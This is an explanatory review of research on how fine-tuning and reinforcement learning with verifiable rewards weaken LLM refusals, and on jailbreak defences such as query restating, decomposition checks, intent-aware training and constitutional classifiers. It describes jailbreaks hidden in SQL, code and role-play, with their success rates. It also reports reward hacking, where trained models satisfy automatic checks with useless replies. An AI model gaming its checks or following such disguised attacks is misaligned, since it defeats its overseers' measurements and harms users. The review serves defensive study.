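Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The share with the top score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Mixing in up to 1,000 safety examples lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure only to about 20%.

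Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new. Or helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness, as in the competing-objectives explanation of jailbreaks, and only in that case would instruction-following itself be the problem.

One of their experiments did train for obedience, using ten examples that taught the models to present themselves as completely obedient. None of the examples was openly harmful. When they tested the models in that role, the share of responses given the top harm score rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. But these examples taught the models to put obedience above everything else, which ordinary instruction data doesn't do.

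Later work confirmed that training on harmless data can make a model less safe, and found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows how often two models gave harmful answers after training on Alpaca.

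| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, while LoRA left it at 68.2%. Training on a hundred everyday instructions shouldn't reduce a model's knowledge that much, so the full fine-tuning was probably too aggressive, which may also explain some of the lost safety. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than five points and its refusals still collapsed.

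Ten safety examples repaired the damage from training on 100 harmless ones, returning the rate of harmful answers to 0%. This suggests that the models could still recognise harm. Guo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a test in which they started the reply with "I'm sorry", which cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama with extra safety training. That test is weaker evidence, because starting the reply with a refusal also made the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to preserve, much less harmful.

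In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on harmless requests it had at first tended to refuse weakened its refusals much more than training it on ordinary harmless data. In their experiments with LoRA, 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples left Llama 3.1 8B with an average harm score of 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help.

The team tested this with four sets of 100 examples that had the same harmless answers but different wordings of the requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training on each set, its average harm score on a separate list of harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. With the original wordings, the score was 1.00. Each score comes from a single training run, but the trend fits the idea that a model that learns to stop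 refusing some harmless requests also refuses less in general.

Ordinary instruction data contains few requests that a model would refuse, so by this account it should do little harm. Training a model not to over-refuse could be riskier, because it uses the same kind of request that caused the harm here.

However, LoRA doesn't always protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on these problems doesn't teach a model to obey users more closely, so this is further evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusals without any conflict between obedience and safety.

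### Paying a model to meet constraints

Fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches a model to imitate good answers. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check. Developers first used it widely for mathematics and code, but it also suits many of the constraints in instructions, because a program can check those too.

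Suppose the prompt asks for a tomato soup recipe in under 100 words, with the word "basil" exactly three times and no commas. A few lines of code can count the words, count the uses of "basil" and look for commas. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add up the results like this:

R = Σᵢ vᵢ mᵢ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't, and the team can use mᵢ and wᵢ to make some constraints count more than others. If both are always 1, a recipe that meets two of the three constraints earns 2 points.

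The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. If there were only four answers, for example, and they earned 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, the average would be 2. Training would then make the model more likely to write answers like the one with 3 points and less likely to write answers like the one with 1.

Pyatkin and colleagues also introduced IFBench, a test with 58 types of constraint absent from IFEval, because they suspected that models had overfit to IFEval's 25 types. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The new training raised an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one.

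The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the recipe, so the reply "basil basil basil" would earn the full reward. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task, and Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggest adding a second reward from a model trained on people's preferences.

### Better at constraints, worse at answering

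Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in leading models. They gave models IFBench requests with and without the constraints and had three judge models rate how well each reply answered the request. All the models did well without constraints, but adding them lowered the quality of the replies, most of all for the models that met the constraints most often. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request without constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00.

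That comparison can't show that the training caused the drop, so the team also trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups. On average, the share of replies that met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The models had learned to exploit the check, which researchers call reward hacking.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the reply, then

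p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x).

The first factor is the chance that the reply meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how likely the reply would be if the request had no constraints, and the reward does not measure it. The team added a small bonus for replies that were about as likely under the original model as that model's own replies. Quality then held steady at 4.59, but the models met the constraints only 34.6% of the time, so the bonus removed more than half of the improvement. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the reply meets the user's intent and uses trap instructions to catch models that exploit the reward.

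The missing factor could matter for safety too. An aligned model is far more likely to refuse a harmful request than to answer it, so p(y | x) is high for a refusal and low for a harmful answer. A reward without this factor gives the model no credit for refusing. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which restores some of that credit, but the penalty was weak in these experiments. This is a reason for concern, but the experiments don't show that the model became less safe. Yoon and colleagues measured the quality of answers, and a model can stop refusing without doing harm, for example by replying to a harmful request with five numbers.

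*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar weakness to instruction tuning in general, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers asked models everyday questions and added a trivial ban, such as no commas or no use of "the". Judge models rated the restricted replies of three small open models and GPT-4o mini 14% to 48% less comprehensive than their unrestricted replies. With commas banned, Llama 3.1 8B's average reply shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

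The models could write fuller answers without the banned item. When the team let them answer freely and then rewrite the answer without it, the rewrites kept 59% to 96% of the original length. The researchers could also predict a reply's length from the model's activations before it began writing, so the ban apparently affected the model's planning of the reply. The base versions of the open models showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's helpfulness to a familiar style of answer. However, the base models received their questions in a different layout and may have had less quality to lose, so the comparison is imperfect.

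If instruction tuning also ties refusals to a familiar style, an unusual format could disrupt them in the same way. That would fit the evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. The study used only harmless questions, however, so it did not test this.

### What happens to refusals

The closest before-and-after test of safety comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They begin with a theory of how a verifiable reward changes a model's behaviour. Let p₀(r) be the original probability that the model gives a certain kind of response r to a prompt, and g(r) the chance that this kind of response earns the reward. The best possible result of training is

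p₁(r) = p₀(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that earn the reward more often become more likely, especially if β is small. If safe and unsafe responses earn it equally often, the balance between them doesn't change.

That condition is plausible for mathematics, since getting a sum right has little to do with safety, but it may not hold for constraints. Suppose a harmful request also demands a 300-word reply in five paragraphs, and the model refuses it 90% of the time. Suppose too that refusals meet the constraints 20% of the time and harmful answers 80%. Training would lower the refusal rate to 83% with β = 1 and to 31% with β = 0.2. If the constraint were instead "under 50 words", refusals would usually meet it and harmful answers might not, so the same training could make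 the model refuse more.

These invented figures apply only to prompts used in training. A careful developer would leave out harmful requests or reward refusals to them. The theory doesn't cover how training on harmless prompts affects the model's responses to harmful ones, so only an experiment can settle that.

Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after training with verifiable rewards for mathematics or code, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate worked solutions.

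The average makes training with rewards look a little safer than it is, because it includes base models that often gave harmful answers before this training. The rate of harmful answers from one of them, a mathematics model, fell from 62.6% to 38.0% on the largest set of prompts. The results for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct are more relevant because it was already an assistant. The table gives its rate of harmful answers on the same 1,000 prompts.

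| Training of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Verifiable rewards for mathematics | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% |

The rise of almost six points after training with verifiable rewards is too large to attribute to chance, though the other four sets of prompts showed little change. But both supervised versions did much worse. Training with rewards seems to harm safety less, perhaps because the model learns from its own answers and is penalised for drifting from its original behaviour.

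However, these experiments didn't train models to follow instructions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites studies in which rewarding correct final answers made models worse at following instructions. It also warns that the longer reasoning such training produces may give attackers more to exploit in jailbreaks.

Amazon's open training recipe would allow a much better test. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, one of them devoted to instruction-following, with a judge model scoring the answers. That stage raised the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%, and the score on a test of keeping to instructions over a long conversation from 31.1% to 55.8%. The main results cover instruction-following, reasoning, coding and tool use, but not safety. Pyatkin and colleagues'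 comparison of benchmarks also leaves out safety. Anyone with the versions of the model from just before and just after the instruction-following stage could compare how often they refuse.

### When better judgement helps an attacker

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Paradox* that a skill other than instruction-following, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, can make models less safe. They designed an attack that exploits a model's own judgement of what is harmful. Across 30 open models, the attack's success rate had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of that judgement.

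General ability probably explains some of that correlation. The models at the bottom of both scales were old or very small, such as Llama 2 7B and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They may simply have failed to follow the attack, as small models did with ciphers.

The team therefore changed the skill directly by training four models with rewards for correct judgements of harm, then training fresh copies with random rewards to worsen their judgement. The table shows the attack's success rate.

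| Model | Original | Better judgement | Worse judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.8% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Falcon3 7B | 19.6% | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 90.3% | 24.4% |

All the changes are in the predicted direction, but only one is large. In the other three models, worse judgement lowered the success rate by one to three points. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same, so the training didn't simply damage the models. Hoang and colleagues didn't report whether the training changed how well the models followed instructions, which the attack also depends on.

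The results are reasonable evidence that an attacker can exploit a model's knowledge of what is harmful. They don't show that good judgement makes a model less safe overall, because direct harmful requests still succeeded less than 3% of the time after either kind of training. They also don't show that models with good judgement are always vulnerable to this attack, which succeeded 99.0% of the time on GPT-5 Chat but only 33.7% on GPT-5, which reasoned before answering.

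### Which instructions come first

A rule such as "don't help anyone make a weapon" is also an instruction. A model that follows instructions better could therefore be safer, provided it follows the right ones when they conflict. Developers try to settle these conflicts with an instruction hierarchy. The developer's own rules come first, then the system prompt from the company running the product, then the user's messages, and finally any text the model reads while it works, such as a web page.

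Many jailbreaks are conflicts of this kind. If a user demands a filled-in table of harmful information and no apologies, the rule against harmful help should override that instruction. A model that applied the hierarchy perfectly could be excellent at filling in tables and still refuse to fill in this one. But the hierarchy can't help if the model doesn't detect the conflict, which may happen with some SQL queries.

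*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from around 2024 applied the hierarchy. The models received contradictory instructions that a program could check. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The table shows how often each model followed a single instruction in a simple prompt, and how often, on average, it obeyed the system prompt when instructions conflicted.

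| Model | Single instruction | System prompt in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |

Following instructions and deciding which ones take priority are evidently different skills. Qwen 7B and GPT-4o mini were about equally good at following a single instruction, but GPT-4o mini obeyed the system prompt nearly five times as often when instructions conflicted. Training that rewards a model for meeting every constraint in the user's message wouldn't necessarily teach it when to ignore one.

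The models also rarely pointed out the contradiction. Claims of authority or expertise influenced them more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user. Geng and colleagues suggest that models pick up such social cues in pretraining, and that these can outweigh later training.

Despite their low scores, these models might not have dropped a safety rule as easily. If a company's default is ten sentences and a user wants five, giving the user five is often sensible. When the system prompt said that its instruction must always be followed, GPT-4o's score on simple prompts rose from 47.0% to 63.8%. Models also get a lot of training on safety rules and presumably very little on sentence counts. But the results do show that a model can follow instructions well and still fail to rank them correctly.

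### Reasoning about written rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, makes safety depend more directly on instruction-following. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering, whereas ordinary refusal training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples.

The developer gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and the model works out which rules apply and writes a reply. A judge model selects the good examples. The developer then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, the model answers new requests, and a judge model with access to the rules scores its replies for further training.

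In principle, this method should help with unusual formats, because a written rule is about what a request would achieve and so applies equally to a sentence and a query. To apply the rule, the model has to work out what the query asks for, and several models refused more attacks when they first restated them in plain language. Better instruction-following should also help, because the model has to apply the rules' conditions and exceptions correctly. But OpenAI used this method for o1, and o1 still answered about half of the harmful queries in two studies.

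*AlphaAlign* (2025) applies verifiable rewards to the same goal. A program checks whether the model refused and compares this with a label that marks the request as harmful or harmless. The model earns the reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and it has to reason about safety first. Unlike deliberative alignment, the method doesn't require examples of that reasoning. It is similar to training on word counts and banned commas, except that it rewards the model for refusing when it should.

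Reasoning by itself doesn't make a model safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with a wide range of attacks, and the three safest were reasoning models (two versions of GPT-OSS and one of Qwen3-Next). But the models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1, were among the least safe, and did consistently worse than the existing models they were built from. They had learned to reason at length, but apparently not to use that reasoning to decide whether to answer.

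## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best-tested defences are separate classifiers that read the request and the reply together. Anthropic's version held up well against people trying to get around it, and it added little computation and few refusals. Telling a model to restate a query in plain language before answering also stopped most attacks on three of four models, but the published test used attacks fixed in advance. Defences probably also block some ordinary database or programming work, but none of the studies appears to measure separately how often this happens.

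### Restating the query

To defend against QueryAttack, Zou and colleagues told the model to pick out the parts of the query, describe the request in ordinary language, and then answer that description. They reasoned that a model that can answer a query should also be able to explain it. Given the soup query, a model would first write something like "The user wants the names of soups that cook in under 20 minutes." If the description is harmful, the model's usual refusal training should apply.

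They tested this on 50 harmful requests, with queries in the style of Python, C++ and SQL. For comparison, they tried an older defence that rewords the input while keeping its meaning. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Reworded input | Restated in plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 90% | 34% |
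| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 68% | 76% |

(The paper gives the drop for Gemini as 74 points, but its own figures give 64. The average drop on the first three models is therefore 60 points, not the stated 63.)

Rewording the prompt did much less, perhaps because a reworded query can still be a query. Randomly changing characters in the prompt can break attacks that depend on an exact string, but it had no effect on Gemini, possibly because a query with a few typos is still easy to read.

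Restating barely helped GPT-3.5, where attack success fell by six points, or three requests. Perhaps the older model described the queries poorly, or described them well and answered anyway. Even on the other three models, about a third of the attacks still worked. The main experiments did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it and adapted, or on harmless queries. The defence only requires the model to write a little more before each answer.

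Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas gave a similar job to the safety checkers in the BreakFun experiments. The checkers copied out a prompt's readable text, judged each piece separately, and flagged the whole prompt if any piece was harmful. Most of the benefit came from the copying. Without it, step-by-step instructions raised detection of BreakFun prompts by only 2 to 11 percentage points on three models, compared with 25 to 41 points for the full procedure. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier of similar size, caught 63% of the prompts.

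BreakFun leaves the harmful request in one readable piece, which the checker can find. A SQL query can split a request across fields that each look harmless, and the study didn't test SQL. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas describe the checking procedure as a probe of how the attack works, "not a defense", and didn't test it against attackers who adapt. The procedure also requires an extra model call for every request.

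The checker that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms. Gemma 3 12B caught every attack but flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, while Qwen3 8B caught 87% of attacks and flagged 3% of those requests.

### Checking what gets lost

Disguised requests are hard to summarise, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this as a warning sign. In their system, *DoubtProbe*, a model breaks the request into labelled parts, and the system then rebuilds the request from those parts alone and compares the result with the original. A plain request for tomato soup should be almost unchanged after rebuilding. But if the words "tomato" and "soup" are scattered through a program, the model may record only that the user wants some code completed, and the rebuilt request won't mention the soup.

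A separate audit checks the original prompt for harm, and the system blocks the request if either check fails. The table shows the success rates of three kinds of attack on Qwen2.5 72B. DAN is a family of role-play prompts.

| Attack | No defence | Comparison only | Audit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

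The comparison works well against requests hidden in code but does almost nothing against role-play, which keeps the request in fluent English. The 15.2% success rate for CodeAttack without a defence looks too low, because the paper's figures for five equal groups of these prompts average about 24%. Even so, the comparison clearly works against code, since it cut the rate for the most successful group from 96.9% to 0.2%.

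Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attackers that could revise their prompts against the defended system. The attackers succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 requests. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but the three methods mainly search for better wording. An attacker that searched for better formats might get past the comparison check more often.

The defence made replies only about 5% slower because its checks run while the model is writing. The system holds back the reply until they finish. The 5% figure measures waiting time on ten prompts. The increase in computation must be considerably larger, since a 72-billion-parameter model runs all the checks.

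The system wrongly refused 2.2% of everyday instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. With Llama 3.1 70B in place of Qwen, those rates were 6.8% and 2.3%. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters several copies of each prompt, had an even lower average attack success rate in the same study (0.4%). But it refused 96% of the harmless requests and took about 14 times as long as the undefended model, so its low attack success rate is of little practical use.

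### Training a model to state the intent

A model can also learn to infer what a user wants without being told to. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to begin every reply with a short account of the user's intent. The training set combined 100 disguised harmful requests with five to ten times as many harmless ones. For each harmful request, a stronger model saw both the disguised and plain versions and wrote down what the user actually wanted. The team did not have the model label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead directly to a needless refusal.

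The table shows how often PAIR succeeded on 100 harmful requests. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that prompts the model to analyse intent, without extra training.

| Model | No defence | Asked to analyse intent | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

PAIR revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies, so this test includes an attacker who adapts. A second adaptive attack, with up to 200 attempts, succeeded on 7% of requests with the trained Llama model and none with GPT-4.1 mini, but still succeeded on 49% with Qwen. Additional safety training of the ordinary kind raised PAIR's success rate on Llama from 88% to 98%.

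The middle column shows that asking for an analysis of intent helped Llama a great deal but Qwen hardly at all. How well such instructions work, including Zou and colleagues' restating prompt, may therefore depend heavily on the model.

Training modestly lowered Llama's scores on three reasoning tests, by between 1.6 and 4.8 percentage points, but did not lower Qwen's. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini also refused harmless questions, such as how to "smash" an exam, less often than before. However, the main experiments include no attacks written as queries or code. Yeo and colleagues left out CipherChat because it succeeded less than half the time even on undefended models.

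*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a separate guard analyses the request and places a written risk report before it, to help the main model recognise any harm. The guard can make one quick pass or investigate in several steps, which takes longer but works better when the harm is well disguised. Both versions reduced the success of five families of jailbreak. The approach suits companies that use someone else's model and can't retrain it.

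All these methods rely on a model to reason correctly about an attacker's prompt. Research in 2025 found that reasoning-based guardrails can be brittle, and training o1 to reason about safety rules only partly protected it against harmful queries.

### Changing what happens inside the model

Training can also act on a model's internal states. Yoosuf and colleagues tested two such methods on versions of Llama 3 8B. "Circuit breakers" penalise internal states associated with harmful output. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training, so that it learns to behave safely even in internal states that no particular prompt produced. In principle, both should carry over to new formats better than training on a list of known attacks.

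The results were mostly disappointing. Simpler encodings usually got through, and much of these small models' apparent resistance to layered attacks came from failing to decode them. Latent adversarial training held up better than expected against the layered attacks. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether either method makes a model refuse harmless ones.

A more obvious remedy is to add queries and schemas to ordinary refusal training. Yoosuf and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with attackers, because a model that resists two disguises separately may still fail when they are combined, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with layered JSON. Ten formats and ten kinds of disguised wording would make 100 pairs to cover, and attackers can invent new notations.

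That count probably overstates the work if training on one format also protects against similar ones, as Claude's results on the data formats suggest it might. Training on a varied sample of formats could then protect against many others. Developers would also need harmless examples in every format they used, or a model might learn to refuse requests just because they use SQL.

### Filtering the request and the reply

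An input filter, like the model it protects, has to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. The filter is often a smaller model, so it may be worse at interpreting the query.

Output filters can more easily catch harmful replies written in plain language. QueryAttack gets its answers in ordinary English, and an answer reads much the same whether the request was a sentence or an SQL query. The filter can therefore detect a harmful answer without interpreting the query or predicting whether a garbled request would produce one.

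Anthropic's classifiers use both approaches. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company wrote down categories of permitted and harmful content, generated training examples from them, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it. The input classifier can catch prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

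Anthropic's summary of its work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that in automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The system didn't significantly increase refusals on Claude.ai, but it used 23.7% more computing power.

An output filter loses much of its advantage if the reply is in code or cipher, because the filter has to decode it. JSON is less of a problem, since the text in its fields is still readable. A readable reply can also mean nothing by itself. If a user asks which of four methods works best and the model answers "B", all the harmful text is in the question. The same problem arises when a schema's fields take only numbers or fixed options. The filter therefore has to check the request too, although even a guardrail that read both the prompt and the schema missed most of the attacks in *When Grammar Guides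 the Attack*.

The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Perez and Sharma (2026), judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Doing this thoroughly for every exchange would be expensive, so a cheap check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. If the cheap check costs c₁, the stronger one costs c₂, and a share q of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

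c₁ + q × c₂.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lighter check uses 0.5% as much computing as the main model, the stronger one uses 40%, and 1% of exchanges need both. The checks then add 0.9% to computing on average. The actual increase is similar, at about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000.

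The low-compute check is a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. It could help with unusual formats if the harm signal returns while the model writes its answer, as it did in the *HARC* experiments. But some probes miss harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing, so developers would need to test them on queries and code. The headline results don't include separate figures for structured or encoded replies.

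### Filters and attackers who adapt

The evidence on attackers who adapt is stronger for these classifiers than for the other defences. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the newer system, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. But an attack that worked on five of the eight questions wouldn't have met that standard.

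The automated attack Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the strongest in Zhu and colleagues' study, got nearly all its test prompts past Anthropic's classifiers. But the attack needs many trials, which a company might notice if it monitors accounts as well as single conversations.

Anthropic has since automated some of its testing. It aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Such a system could also search for weaknesses in particular formats.

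Success against a known attack is weaker evidence. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocking it mattered because the technique had prompted US export controls, but the figure is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new technique.

Monitoring can catch some of what the filters miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude now assesses each conversation just after it replies. Prompted by a short added instruction, it judges whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

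Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A model that can interpret a SQL query well enough to answer it is well placed to classify it afterwards. But these percentages leave out any harmful structured requests that both missed. The false-positive rate is also much higher than the newer filters' refusal rate, though this is more tolerable if a false alarm leads to a review and the user still gets an answer.

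More filtering may never remove the risk entirely. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power will miss some of them. In their experiments, more filtering lowered the rate of harmful output until it levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the output still counted as harmful could be harmless, and the experiments only weakly support a general limit.

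### Ordinary SQL, JSON and code

A defence that treats unusual structure as suspicious could be a nuisance to programmers, who often send models queries, schemas and code. In the BreakFun experiments, the closest test of this problem, the checkers correctly passed 99–100% of ordinary technical requests, some containing code. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas did not test harmless prompts with large schemas, where they think false alarms are most likely.

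DoubtProbe could have a similar problem. A long but harmless program may lose details when a model summarises and rebuilds it, much as a disguised attack does. The study's harmless requests came from a set of everyday instructions and a set of suspicious-looking questions, neither designed to test this. Yeo and colleagues likewise measured needless refusals on questions in plain English.

Even the very low refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers doesn't show how often they refuse database queries, because it is an average over all traffic. If database queries made up 2% of that traffic and accounted for every refusal, 2.5% of them would be refused, fifty times the average. There is no reason to think refusals are that concentrated, but the average can't rule it out.

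This would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could take harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a pharmacist's question about which medicines are dangerous in overdose, and put each one to a model with and without the defence, both as a sentence and as a SQL query. If the defended model refused more of the queries than the sentences, and the undefended model didn't show the same gap, the extra refusals would be a side effect of the defence.
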